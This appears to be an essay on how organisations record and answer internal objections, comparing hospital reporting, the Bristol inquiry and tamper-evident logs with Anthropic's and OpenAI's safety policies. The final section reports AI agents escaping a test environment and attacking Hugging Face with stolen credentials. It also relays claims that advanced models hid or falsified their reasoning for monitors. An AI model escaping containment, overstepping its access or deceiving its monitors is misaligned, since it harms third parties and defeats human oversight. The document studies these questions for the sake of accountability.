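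In a 2019 study, HHS OIG found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80 per cent of those believed its feedback had helped to prevent harm. But this is the hospitals' own opinion, and it doesn't show that the privilege made anyone franker. They might have found the feedback just as useful without the privilege.

More direct evidence comes from hospitals that doubt the protection. In the 2025 review, patient safety organisations and experts told the inspector general that mistrust of the privilege makes some providers less willing to report, which suggests that legal exposure does affect what hospitals write down. However, the inspector general interviewed only five patient safety organisations, four hospitals and a handful of experts and officials, and did not independently verify everything they said. The interviews also mainly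 concern institutions' fears. A nurse may worry more about the surgeon than about a court, and a privilege against subpoenas doesn't stop the surgeon's friends in the hospital from reading her report.

Experts at a patient safety advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be using the privilege to avoid being held responsible for substandard care, for instance by reporting an event only to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general treated this as an allegation. The health department's finding about destroyed originals makes it more plausible, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

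Secrecy also hasn't produced much national learning. The Act created a national database to which patient safety organisations can send their reports. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one organisation told the HHS inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that the health department would punish them for what they disclosed. The inspector general recommended that the agency in charge clarify how the database protects and uses hospitals' reports, and marked the recommendation as implemented in March 2026.

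The Act applies only to health care, so an AI developer would need other rules, such as lawyer-client privilege, for similar protection. It could still divide its records the same way and avoid the nurse's problem. In the invented case of the model release, the decision log would hold the safety researcher's figure of 9 failures in 40 attempts, her request for six weeks and the executive's reply. Her suspicion that he was thinking mainly about a rival's product could go in a confidential review. The company would then have no need to withhold the objection to protect the speculation.

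### How much harm the reports miss

Candour matters only if people file reports. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared incident reports with a national sample of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that the reports captured only 14 per cent of harmful events. Every hospital in the study had a reporting system, and administrators relied heavily on these systems to find problems.

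Fear doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. According to hospital administrators, staff did not regard 61 per cent of all the events as reportable. Another 25 per cent were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported in that case. Fear may explain some of this smaller group, but so could haste or forgetfulness.

HHS OIG published a later study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in July 2025. The table combines its results, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, with those of the earlier study. Some of the earlier results come from Levy's *Tracking Adverse Events* (2012).

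| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Systems counted | Incident reports | Incident reports and other surveillance |
| Events captured | 14% | 35% (94 of 266) |
| Events missed | 86% | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Changes that followed | 5 changes of policy | 11 improvements |

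The later study also counted harm that hospitals found in ways other than staff reports, so the rise from 14 to 35 per cent does not show that staff became more willing to report. Hospitals most often detected the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 per cent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 per cent). They were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported five of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report.

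These studies counted injuries, not objections, so they can't show what share of disagreements staff record, which may be even lower. An inspector can look for an injured patient's symptoms years later, but a warning that nobody wrote down survives only in people's memories. The reasons staff gave are relevant to AI developers too. If employees think incident reports are for accidents, a researcher who finds a weak safeguard before release may not realise that she should file one.

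### England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can raise concerns with a person as well as on a form. Freedom to Speak Up guardians take concerns in confidence, try to get the organisation to respond, and make sure the person who raised the concern hears the outcome. More than 1,500 guardians work in hospitals, hospices and other health bodies, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

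Guardians handled 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and 38,158 in 2024/25. From April to September 2025 they received 18,113, almost the same number as in the same months of 2024. As with the State Department's channel, the totals are hard to interpret, because more cases could mean greater trust in the guardians or more trouble at work.

Only 17 per cent of cases in those six months involved patient safety or the quality of care, while 42 per cent involved inappropriate attitudes or behaviour (a case can fall into several categories). About 12 per cent were anonymous, and 2.6 per cent showed signs that the worker had suffered for speaking up. Of the 5,304 workers who gave feedback, 74 per cent said they would speak up again. However, there were more than three times as many cases as responses, and unhappy users may have been less likely to answer.

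A separate survey of NHS staff in 2025 suggests that getting a response to concerns is a greater problem than finding a way to raise them. About 71 per cent felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55 per cent were confident that their organisation would address them. The survey's overall score for speaking up fell to its lowest in five years.

The national office that trained and supported the guardians closed at the end of June 2026, after a government-commissioned review recommended moving its work elsewhere. The guardians remain, and the 2026/27 standard NHS contract still requires them. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, now collects the figures and supports the guardians, while their employers are responsible for training them. The Care Quality Commission,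 which inspects hospitals, checks the arrangements in NHS trusts, the organisations that run most hospitals.

The change has narrowed the national record. NHS England has paused data collection from general practices and private providers for 2026/27, so new totals will not be comparable with the old ones. The national office's reviews of how particular groups of staff fare when they speak up have also ended. Some of those consulted worried that guardians would hesitate to seek advice from NHS England because it is also a regulator. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts had warned of a "chilling effect" on staff.

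Even the fuller figures could not have shown whether anyone had objected to a particular operation, because the organisations submit anonymised counts. These can show that a hospital has an unusual number of complaints, but an investigator looking into one death would need the guardian's own file.

### Bristol: many warnings and no shared record

The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Summary* (2001) estimates that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery in Bristol than would have been expected at a typical English unit. The public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary described Bristol as "awash with data" and found that there was enough information to raise questions from the late 1980s onwards.

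The unit's own annual reports contained some of the figures. For 1989/90, the death rate for children under one was 37.5 per cent, against 18.8 per cent nationally. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns* explains that the reports circulated in the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them. The unit stopped producing them after 1989/90 because the doctor responsible had taken on another post and no longer had time.

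Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, thought the operations were taking too long. In August 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the manager in charge, about a misleading statement in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. The letter also called the death rate for babies "one of the highest in the country". Roylance thought the letter was about the application and telephoned Bolsin to answer that point. Bolsin had expected him to respond to it as a concern about the surgery. A separate letter about the deaths would have been harder to misread.

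In July 1991 Bolsin drafted minutes of a meeting between surgeons, anaesthetists and heart specialists. He wrote that people had thought the death rate was "reaching crisis proportions", though the crisis had been averted. A fellow anaesthetist, Sally Masey, told him the minutes would not be circulated and that he should not take any more.

Records of later warnings ended up in many places. In June 1994 six anaesthetists drafted a letter about "unacceptably high mortality" in one operation on newborn babies. Each signed a draft, but no draft had all six signatures. According to the inquiry, their clinical director took a version to Roylance, by then the trust's chief executive. Roylance said he did not see it until he had retired. The next month a health department official, Peter Doyle, received an envelope in a taxi and learned from Bolsin that it contained data on the surgery. Doyle filed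 it without looking at the data, but wrote to the hospital to ask for reassurance. Roylance replied that the trust's board was aware of the problem, but nobody had told the board.

On 11 January 1995 nine doctors met to decide whether to operate on Joshua Loveday, who was 18 months old. All agreed that there were no clinical reasons to cancel. Bolsin still dissented. The inquiry's chapter gives his grounds only through the recollection of James Wisheart, the senior surgeon and medical director, who remembered "institutional reasons" with "political consequences". Joshua died after the operation the next day. A minister told Parliament that the health department had heard about staff's concerns beforehand but did not advise against operating, because it considered this a matter of clinical judgement (Hansard, 1996).

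The doctors who ignored Bolsin sometimes had reasonable grounds. His figures on one condition contained an error, and he later apologised for it. He avoided showing his data to the surgeons because he feared losing access to more, and he presented none at a meeting that colleagues had called in January 1994 to discuss the results. The next month he told the health department that further investigation by its officials would help little at that stage, though he didn't rule it out. Still, the hospital could have settled the argument by having someone independent check the numbers, but it did not arrange an outside review until after Joshua's death. A statement to the House of Commons credited Bolsin with triggering the events that led to the suspension of the surgery (Hansard, 2001).

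The inquiry also had to choose between conflicting memories. It describes a meeting in December 1993 at which two professors raised their concerns with Wisheart and presented data. Wisheart remembered discussing the appointment of a new surgeon, but no concerns or data. One of the professors did keep a note of a meeting in November 1994, and it recorded an agreement to tabulate the results and discuss them openly. If such meetings had been recorded in a shared log, the trust's board could have read it in 1994, though it might not have changed the surgeons' minds.

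### Making a log hard to rewrite

A log is good evidence only if readers can be sure that no one improved it afterwards. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem because their charts often end up in court. Medicare requires the person responsible for each entry in a hospital chart to date, time and authenticate it. Staff should mark late notes as late, so that a reader can tell what they wrote during an emergency from what they wrote once they knew the outcome.

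Corrections should leave the original visible. On paper, a nurse draws a single line through a mistake, so that it stays legible, and adds her initials and the date. Electronic charts do this with an audit trail, which the software writes automatically. When someone opens or changes a chart, the trail records the user's account, the time and the action, and a well-designed system keeps the earlier wording. Suppose the surgeon in the example opens the chart at 9 a.m., adds "told nurse to call back if no improvement", and enters the time as 2:10. The chart alone might mislead a reader, but the trail would show that he wrote the line two and a half hours after the patient died.

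The trail also shows who opened a record. At an AI developer, it could show whether the executive had opened the researcher's test results before approving the release, though it would be weaker evidence that he had read them. Managers could misuse the trail to find out who had looked at a sensitive file, so somebody outside the chain of command should control access to it.

A fixed retention period prevents people from waiting until something has gone wrong to decide what to delete. Medicare requires hospitals to keep charts for at least five years, and some states require longer. In the invented case, the attack came a year after the release. If the company had automatically deleted internal messages after 90 days, the researcher's warning would have been gone by then, without anybody intending to hide it.

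All these safeguards depend on the organisation that keeps the log. An administrator with enough access might be able to change both an entry and its audit trail. A company can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short code calculated from a text. Anyone with the same text can repeat the calculation and get the same code, but even a small change to the text produces a different one.

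A toy version shows how this works for a log. The fingerprint starts at 1. For each new entry, the log multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps only the last two digits. The researcher's log has three entries: 9 failed attempts, a request for 6 weeks, and 2 days left before the launch. Later, someone changes the 9 to a 4.

| Entry | Original log | Altered log |
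|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 1 × 7 + 9 = 16 | 1 × 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Weeks requested | 16 × 7 + 6 = 118, keep 18 | 11 × 7 + 6 = 83 |
| Days before launch | 18 × 7 + 2 = 128, keep 28 | 83 × 7 + 2 = 583, keep 83 |

If the company published 28 on the day of the launch, it could not later pass off the altered log as the original, because an investigator who repeated the calculation on it would get 83. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so the final number depends on every entry in the log.

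This toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 100 possible fingerprints. A forger who also changed the request from 6 weeks to 41 would get 28 again. Real functions such as SHA-256 have 2²⁵⁶ possible results, a number with 78 digits, and their designers intended such matches to be impractical to find. Researchers have broken older functions, so a company should fingerprint its old logs again with a newer function before the current one becomes unsafe.

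Publishing the fingerprint doesn't reveal the log. But the company should add random text to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry and test the guess. The company also has to put the fingerprint where it can't be quietly changed, such as in a newspaper or a regulator's files. Digital signatures, a related technique, already protect many official documents. In the government's electronic copy of the 2005 Act, for example, the Government Publishing Office attests that nobody has altered the file since its release.

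A fingerprint can't show that an entry was true, or that anybody made an entry at all. It would not have helped with the minutes that Bolsin stopped keeping. A company could partly fix this by giving each objector a receipt with her entry's number in the log and its fingerprint. If the company later produced a log without that entry, she could prove that something was missing, even if she no longer worked there and had no copy of what she wrote.

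## What AI developers' own rules put on record

An AI developer could adopt any of the practices described so far without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published the steps they follow before approving a risky model. Neither company's steps include a dissent form like the NRC's or NASA's, though both companies give employees some chance to object in writing. The details of each company's process determine who would read the objection and whether anyone would have to reply.

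### Feedback on Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then collects internal feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. They then share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback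 with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors.

An employee who comments on a risk report therefore has two advantages that Thiokol's engineers lacked in 1986. The people making the final decision receive the criticism before they decide, without relying on a manager to mention it. Those who oversee the decision-makers also receive it, but only after the decision, so acting on it would mean reversing that decision.

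The published policy doesn't specify whether feedback is passed up word for word or as a summary, whether commenters are named, or whether anyone must reply. A summary could leave out the hypothetical researcher's figure of 9 in 40. Even if a director received her exact words, the file wouldn't have to show what the chief executive thought of them.

Timing is a bigger problem for her. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a regular schedule, not with each new model. It must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. But the policy sets out the feedback steps only for the regular reports. If one report appeared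 in January and the next was due in May, the researcher, writing two days before a March launch, would have no draft to comment on. She could e-mail the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases, but the published policy wouldn't require the officer to pass her message to the board.

The next risk report might still mention her objection. In it, Anthropic has to review the decisions it made between reports to use certain models internally, explaining how it made them and whether they still look reasonable given new information. A frank account of how the company reached a decision would include any serious objection. But the policy doesn't explicitly require that, and the review covers internal use, so it might miss her objection to a public release.

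The report she would be commenting on might also leave out the danger she had found. The policy lists four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It doesn't list models that help users break into computer systems. Anthropic can choose to add other dangers to a report, and it deals with many through separate rules on how customers may use its models.

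### When Anthropic's board and the Trust must approve

The board and the Trust must approve a risk report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway. Suppose 60 criminals would each use a new model to carry out one attack, and 55 of them would otherwise have used a rival's product to do the same. The new model would be used in 60 attacks but would cause only five additional ones.

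The executive in the invented case made this kind of argument when he replied that a rival already sold a comparable model. The argument can be fair, but two companies could each justify a launch by pointing to the other. Requiring two more bodies to approve such an argument is therefore one of the policy's more useful checks, and it gives an objector a reason to identify which argument she disputes.

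The executive also relied on account monitoring, so somebody would have to decide whether the rival's product had played a "major role". Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. That officer is also one of the two people who could approve the report alone if the answer were no. An employee who thought the officer had answered wrongly could report a breach of the policy, and the company would have more reason to consider that report than a complaint about the release itself.

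In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not yet requested a review. The trustees may have seen no need, because METR was reviewing Anthropic's reports anyway.

A full outside review is required when a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, so the requirement may soon apply.

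The policy is much more explicit about disagreement by outside reviewers than by employees. In a full review, the reviewers must state whether they disagree with any key claim and why. They also assess whether the redactions hide anything material to those disagreements. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings and may restrict them only to protect confidential information, so they are free to criticise the company's conduct. Employees who make the same criticism in internal feedback have no right to have it published.

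Not every outside review has followed these terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to the work before the company announced closer access for evaluators and expected different terms in future. Even a full review may come too late to affect the original decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

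### What Anthropic's staff and the public can read

Anthropic gives the complete risk report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, all of those staff were supposed to get the complete version. The company said it made the change because it had grown and because some information relevant to the risk assessment is sensitive. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the employees who get the complete report.

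Anthropic expects these readers to act as a check, since they know what the company has removed and can raise concerns if they think the public version omits too much. In August, for example, one of them could have objected that the public report left out the company's doubt about how much research had sped up.

However, the policy entitles the 200 to the final report but not to the feedback on it. If seven employees raised the same doubt about a claim, the board could see all seven comments, but the employees, who are best able to judge them, might each think no one else shared their doubt.

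Anthropic may remove material from the public version of the report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting trade secrets, keeping dangerous information from spreading and protecting someone's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a brief reason, so readers can see that something is missing. But objections in the internal feedback were never part of the report, so the company can leave them out without disclosing a redaction.

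Anthropic already publishes some opinions alongside its own. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes about two pages in which Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the report's assessment of misalignment risk. Its annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust. A minority report by employees would need no more space than either, but it would need a rule that lets the dissenters decide whether to include it, since a company that can choose its commentators can also leave out an awkward one.

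Anthropic also plans to keep far more records of how it builds its models. One goal is an "eyes on everything" system that would gather logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, such as security threats, training data that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models, and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Such logs could show when somebody weakened a safeguard or shortened a test, but not necessarily why, or who advised against it. This is because the company describes them as a way to detect problems, not as a record of its decisions.

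### Breaking a rule and disagreeing with a decision

Anthropic treats a claim that it broke its own policy much more formally than a comment on a risk report. Staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report. The options include at least one executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

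The company must promptly investigate each report, document it and the findings, and take corrective action if the claim proves true. The board gets quarterly updates on all these reports, including those that investigators reject. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

These rules produce most of a dissent record by preserving the complaint and the company's findings, but they apply only to potential breaches of the policy. An employee could report a breach if the chief executive relied mainly on rivals' models to justify a launch and never asked the board and the Trust to approve the report. But if they had approved it at his request, an employee who considered the comparison badly wrong would have no breach to report.

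Whether a complaint counts as noncompliance depends little on how serious the danger is. A launch may comply with the policy even if a safety researcher thinks it will get people killed, while minor lapses can count as noncompliance. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways the company fell short of its policy in the first year, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. The company judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

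Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An employee who thought the safeguards inadequate could therefore argue that continuing would break the policy. In the new version, many of the most demanding standards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company also publishes safety goals for itself but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

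Anthropic's reason for the change is that a careful developer that paused alone might leave less careful ones to set the pace of AI development. The change also means that some objections an employee could once have framed as reports of noncompliance, which the company must investigate, are now disagreements about whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Employees can still report noncompliance with the firm commitments that remain, such as keeping protections against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before.

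In the same month, the company added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. This helps someone who suspects a breach but isn't ready to accuse anyone. But the policy's duties to investigate, document and inform the board apply to reports, so an employee who has only had a conversation can't assume that anyone recorded it.

Anthropic's noncompliance policy also doesn't cover every violation of law or other kind of misconduct, as AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out when Anthropic published it. The company handled the rest under separate policies that were not public. But the noncompliance policy appeared to AIWI to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees.

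An employee can also take a disagreement outside the company. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. The promise includes nothing about confidentiality agreements, so the researcher could probably say that she thought the release was unsafe but might not be free to publish the figure of 9 failures in 40 attempts. Outsiders would find her warning much harder to assess without that figure.

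About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could ask for evidence that internal feedback reached the board and the Trust. That would be a valuable test of the policy's only route for ordinary disagreement, even though the review isn't meant to judge whether the decisions were sound.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

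OpenAI has a standing committee for the job that Anthropic gives to whoever comments on a report. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its preparations for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself, so the invented researcher's subject would fit this framework better, provided the model was capable enough.

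The process begins with a capabilities report, which describes what a model can do in tests, and a safeguards report, which describes how severe harm could occur, what the company has done to prevent it, and how well those measures work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend releasing the model, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a more limited release. It tries to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. If someone asked for a six-week delay, for example, the group might instead propose releasing the model to fewer customers.

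The group only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it can't block a decision by refusing to finish its work. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

The people who can overrule the group also choose its members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed. Executives need advisers whose judgement they trust, and this arrangement doesn't make the members dishonest. But a member who often recommends delay has reason to wonder whether they will be reappointed, which makes it more important to know what the group writes down.

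OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. The researcher's 9 failures in 40 attempts would belong in the safeguards report, which must include details of how well each safeguard works. If she got the figure included, it would probably stay in the company's files along with the group's response. OpenAI's commitment to keep a lasting record is stronger than the one Anthropic makes for its internal feedback.

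The framework doesn't require the group to record disagreement among its members. The group's chair makes any final decision on its behalf. If five members favoured release and two wanted to wait, the record could contain a single recommendation to release, with reasons that only the five accepted. The chair could attach the other two members' view, but they would have no right to require this.

The record could also be incomplete when a recommendation is rejected, because the framework requires OpenAI to document the group's reasoning but doesn't require the same of the executive who overrules it. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An employee who read that the group had advised waiting, and then saw the model go on sale, could work out that leadership had disagreed, but the summary wouldn't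 have to explain why.

The public would have less information. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, its reasoning for the decision and any other information about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". An objection that leadership overruled was, almost by definition, not decisive, so the company could publish everything the framework calls for without mentioning it.

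OpenAI's rule on comparisons with rivals is more open than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI may lower its safeguards because another developer has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if it publicly acknowledges doing so, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The executive's remark about a rival could therefore have led to a public statement at OpenAI, or to a vote by the board and the Trust at Anthropic. The statement would let outsiders dispute the reason, but the vote would be more likely to stop the launch.

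Employees can use OpenAI's process for raising concerns if they suspect a violation of the framework or are worried "about its implementation". This makes it broader than Anthropic's noncompliance process, and an employee who thinks a safeguard doesn't work could use it. But OpenAI promises to track and investigate only potential noncompliance, so a concern about a permitted decision might again go unanswered.

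Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate a violation of the framework from a disagreement about it. The framework requires the company to stop further development of a model with the most dangerous level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, disclosed early evidence that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, and set out stronger safeguards. An employee who thought those safeguards too weak could call the continued work a violation. The company could reply that it had specified adequate safeguards and that the employee merely disagreed about what counts as adequate.

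On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

### A written justification for accepting risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the other framework's and similar to the one in California's law. OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If it finds the risk acceptable, it must document why, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

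That last requirement would have improved the record in the invented case. The executive would have had to write something like "this assumes that monitoring detects split requests before an attacker gets into a system". A later reader could check that assumption without guessing what he meant by saying that monitoring would catch offenders. The company could also notice when the assumption failed, perhaps months before the hospital attack.

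A justification explains why a risk is acceptable, so its author has little reason to present the opposing case well. Recommendations from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". The published framework doesn't require the company to include recommendations it rejected, disagreements within the group or employees' objections. OpenAI describes the framework as a public summary for European purposes, so its internal rules may go further.

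In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. It aspired to eventually produce a full "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but was still working on a framework for this.

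Documentation during training would help with decisions for which a release review comes too late, such as the manager's choice in January to shorten the safeguard tests. Someone would have to write that the shorter tests were good enough, and a colleague could then dispute that specific claim. The file would still need a place for the disagreement, and whoever approved the training run would need to answer it.

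### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A written procedure also depends on the people who supply its evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and added that responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams. Separate people took charge of biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

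OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin noted that the two sides agreed that senior people inside existing teams handled different subjects. Constantin also acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

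For dissent, whether anyone still assesses a model as a whole matters more than whether this counts as disbanding a team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team did, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain could. Under either arrangement, a cyber specialist can report that a safeguard fails in 9 of 40 attempts. But if each specialist answers for only one risk, it is harder to object that several moderate risks together justify a delay when none would alone. A separate team can also object in its own name, which gives its members some protection, as an intelligence agency's footnote does for its analysts.

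### Where an objection would go

Some proposals would add another body, such as the board Stix and colleagues recommend to oversee internal use of models. That board could hear objections before a model reached customers, which would help with internal decisions that no release review covers. But Anthropic already has a board and a Trust, and OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee. Another body would improve the record only if its rules also required someone to write down the objection and the reply.

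The table compares the two companies' published rules on a decision that breaks no policy, except in its last row.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Staff who give feedback on the risk report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate |
| Role of the board | Informed afterwards; must approve, with the Trust, if comparison with rivals plays a major role | A committee can review decisions; the board can reverse them |
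| Where an objection could appear | Internal feedback | Safeguards report, or the group's documented reasoning |
| Duty to record a split view | None for staff; outside reviewers must state disagreements in a full review | None |
| Duty to answer an objection | None | None; the group must document its own reasoning |
| What other staff can read | Complete report for at least 200, a lightly redacted one for others with regular clearance | On request, a summary of tests and the group's recommendation |
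| What the public can read | Risk report with redactions disclosed | Test results and reasons for the decision, sometimes redacted or summarised |
| If an employee alleges a breach | Investigation, written findings and quarterly updates to the board | Tracking and appropriate investigation |

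## How objections inside AI developers have come to light

Outsiders have learned of most of the objections they know about through newspapers, lawsuits, resignations and dismissals, rather than through the channels set out in companies' published rules. The best-known cases come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### Warnings at OpenAI before its models escaped

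Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. In July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped and used stolen credentials to attack Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

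The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reprinted it. The public therefore learned of the warning at least eight weeks after learning of the escape.

The Times reported that the executives answered the employees, although it also wrote that the executives ignored them. The exchange comes close to a complete dissent record. The reply is revealing because the employees had raised a question about monitoring and the executives answered with a deadline. OpenAI now says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times. That general statement doesn't show whether the executives had better reasons for going ahead, such as safeguards that the two employees didn't know about.

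The names of the employees and executives are not public, and neither are the exact dates. Outsiders also do not know whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board saw the e-mails. Better monitoring might have stopped the agents early enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, or it might only have told the company sooner that they had escaped. To determine which, an investigator would need to know what monitoring the employees wanted and how the agents got out.

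According to the same Times article, independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. A decision log that collects sensitive objections and describes every weak safeguard would be useful to an attacker, so a company would have to protect it at least as well as it protects its models.

### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

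In November 2026, more than two dozen people described a much broader disagreement to Mills, a reporter at Axios. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some people wanted to keep the models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees who knew about the models feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

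An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose first stage of training Anthropic had delayed to allow for more security. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that staff were worried.

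The number of sources is hard to interpret. They were people "familiar with the internal debates", and some of those who described the arguments over training worked outside the two companies. Two dozen people can report that many of their colleagues are afraid, but not exactly how many. A public letter about slowing AI development gives a firmer number. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing a general letter doesn't show what an employee thinks of any particular model.

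Mills does not cite any memo, e-mail or minutes. Outsiders can't tell whether any of her sources raised the objection with anyone who had the power to stop a release, or what answer they received. Her article also doesn't identify a specific proposal they opposed, so a later investigator could not use it to show what an executive knew about a given model on a given day.

The article had the advantage of appearing while the companies were still arguing about what to do, and politicians responded within a day or so. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. These are demands for general rules, which is probably all that a general alarm could support. To question a company about one release, a senator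 would have needed to know which model had worried its staff and why.

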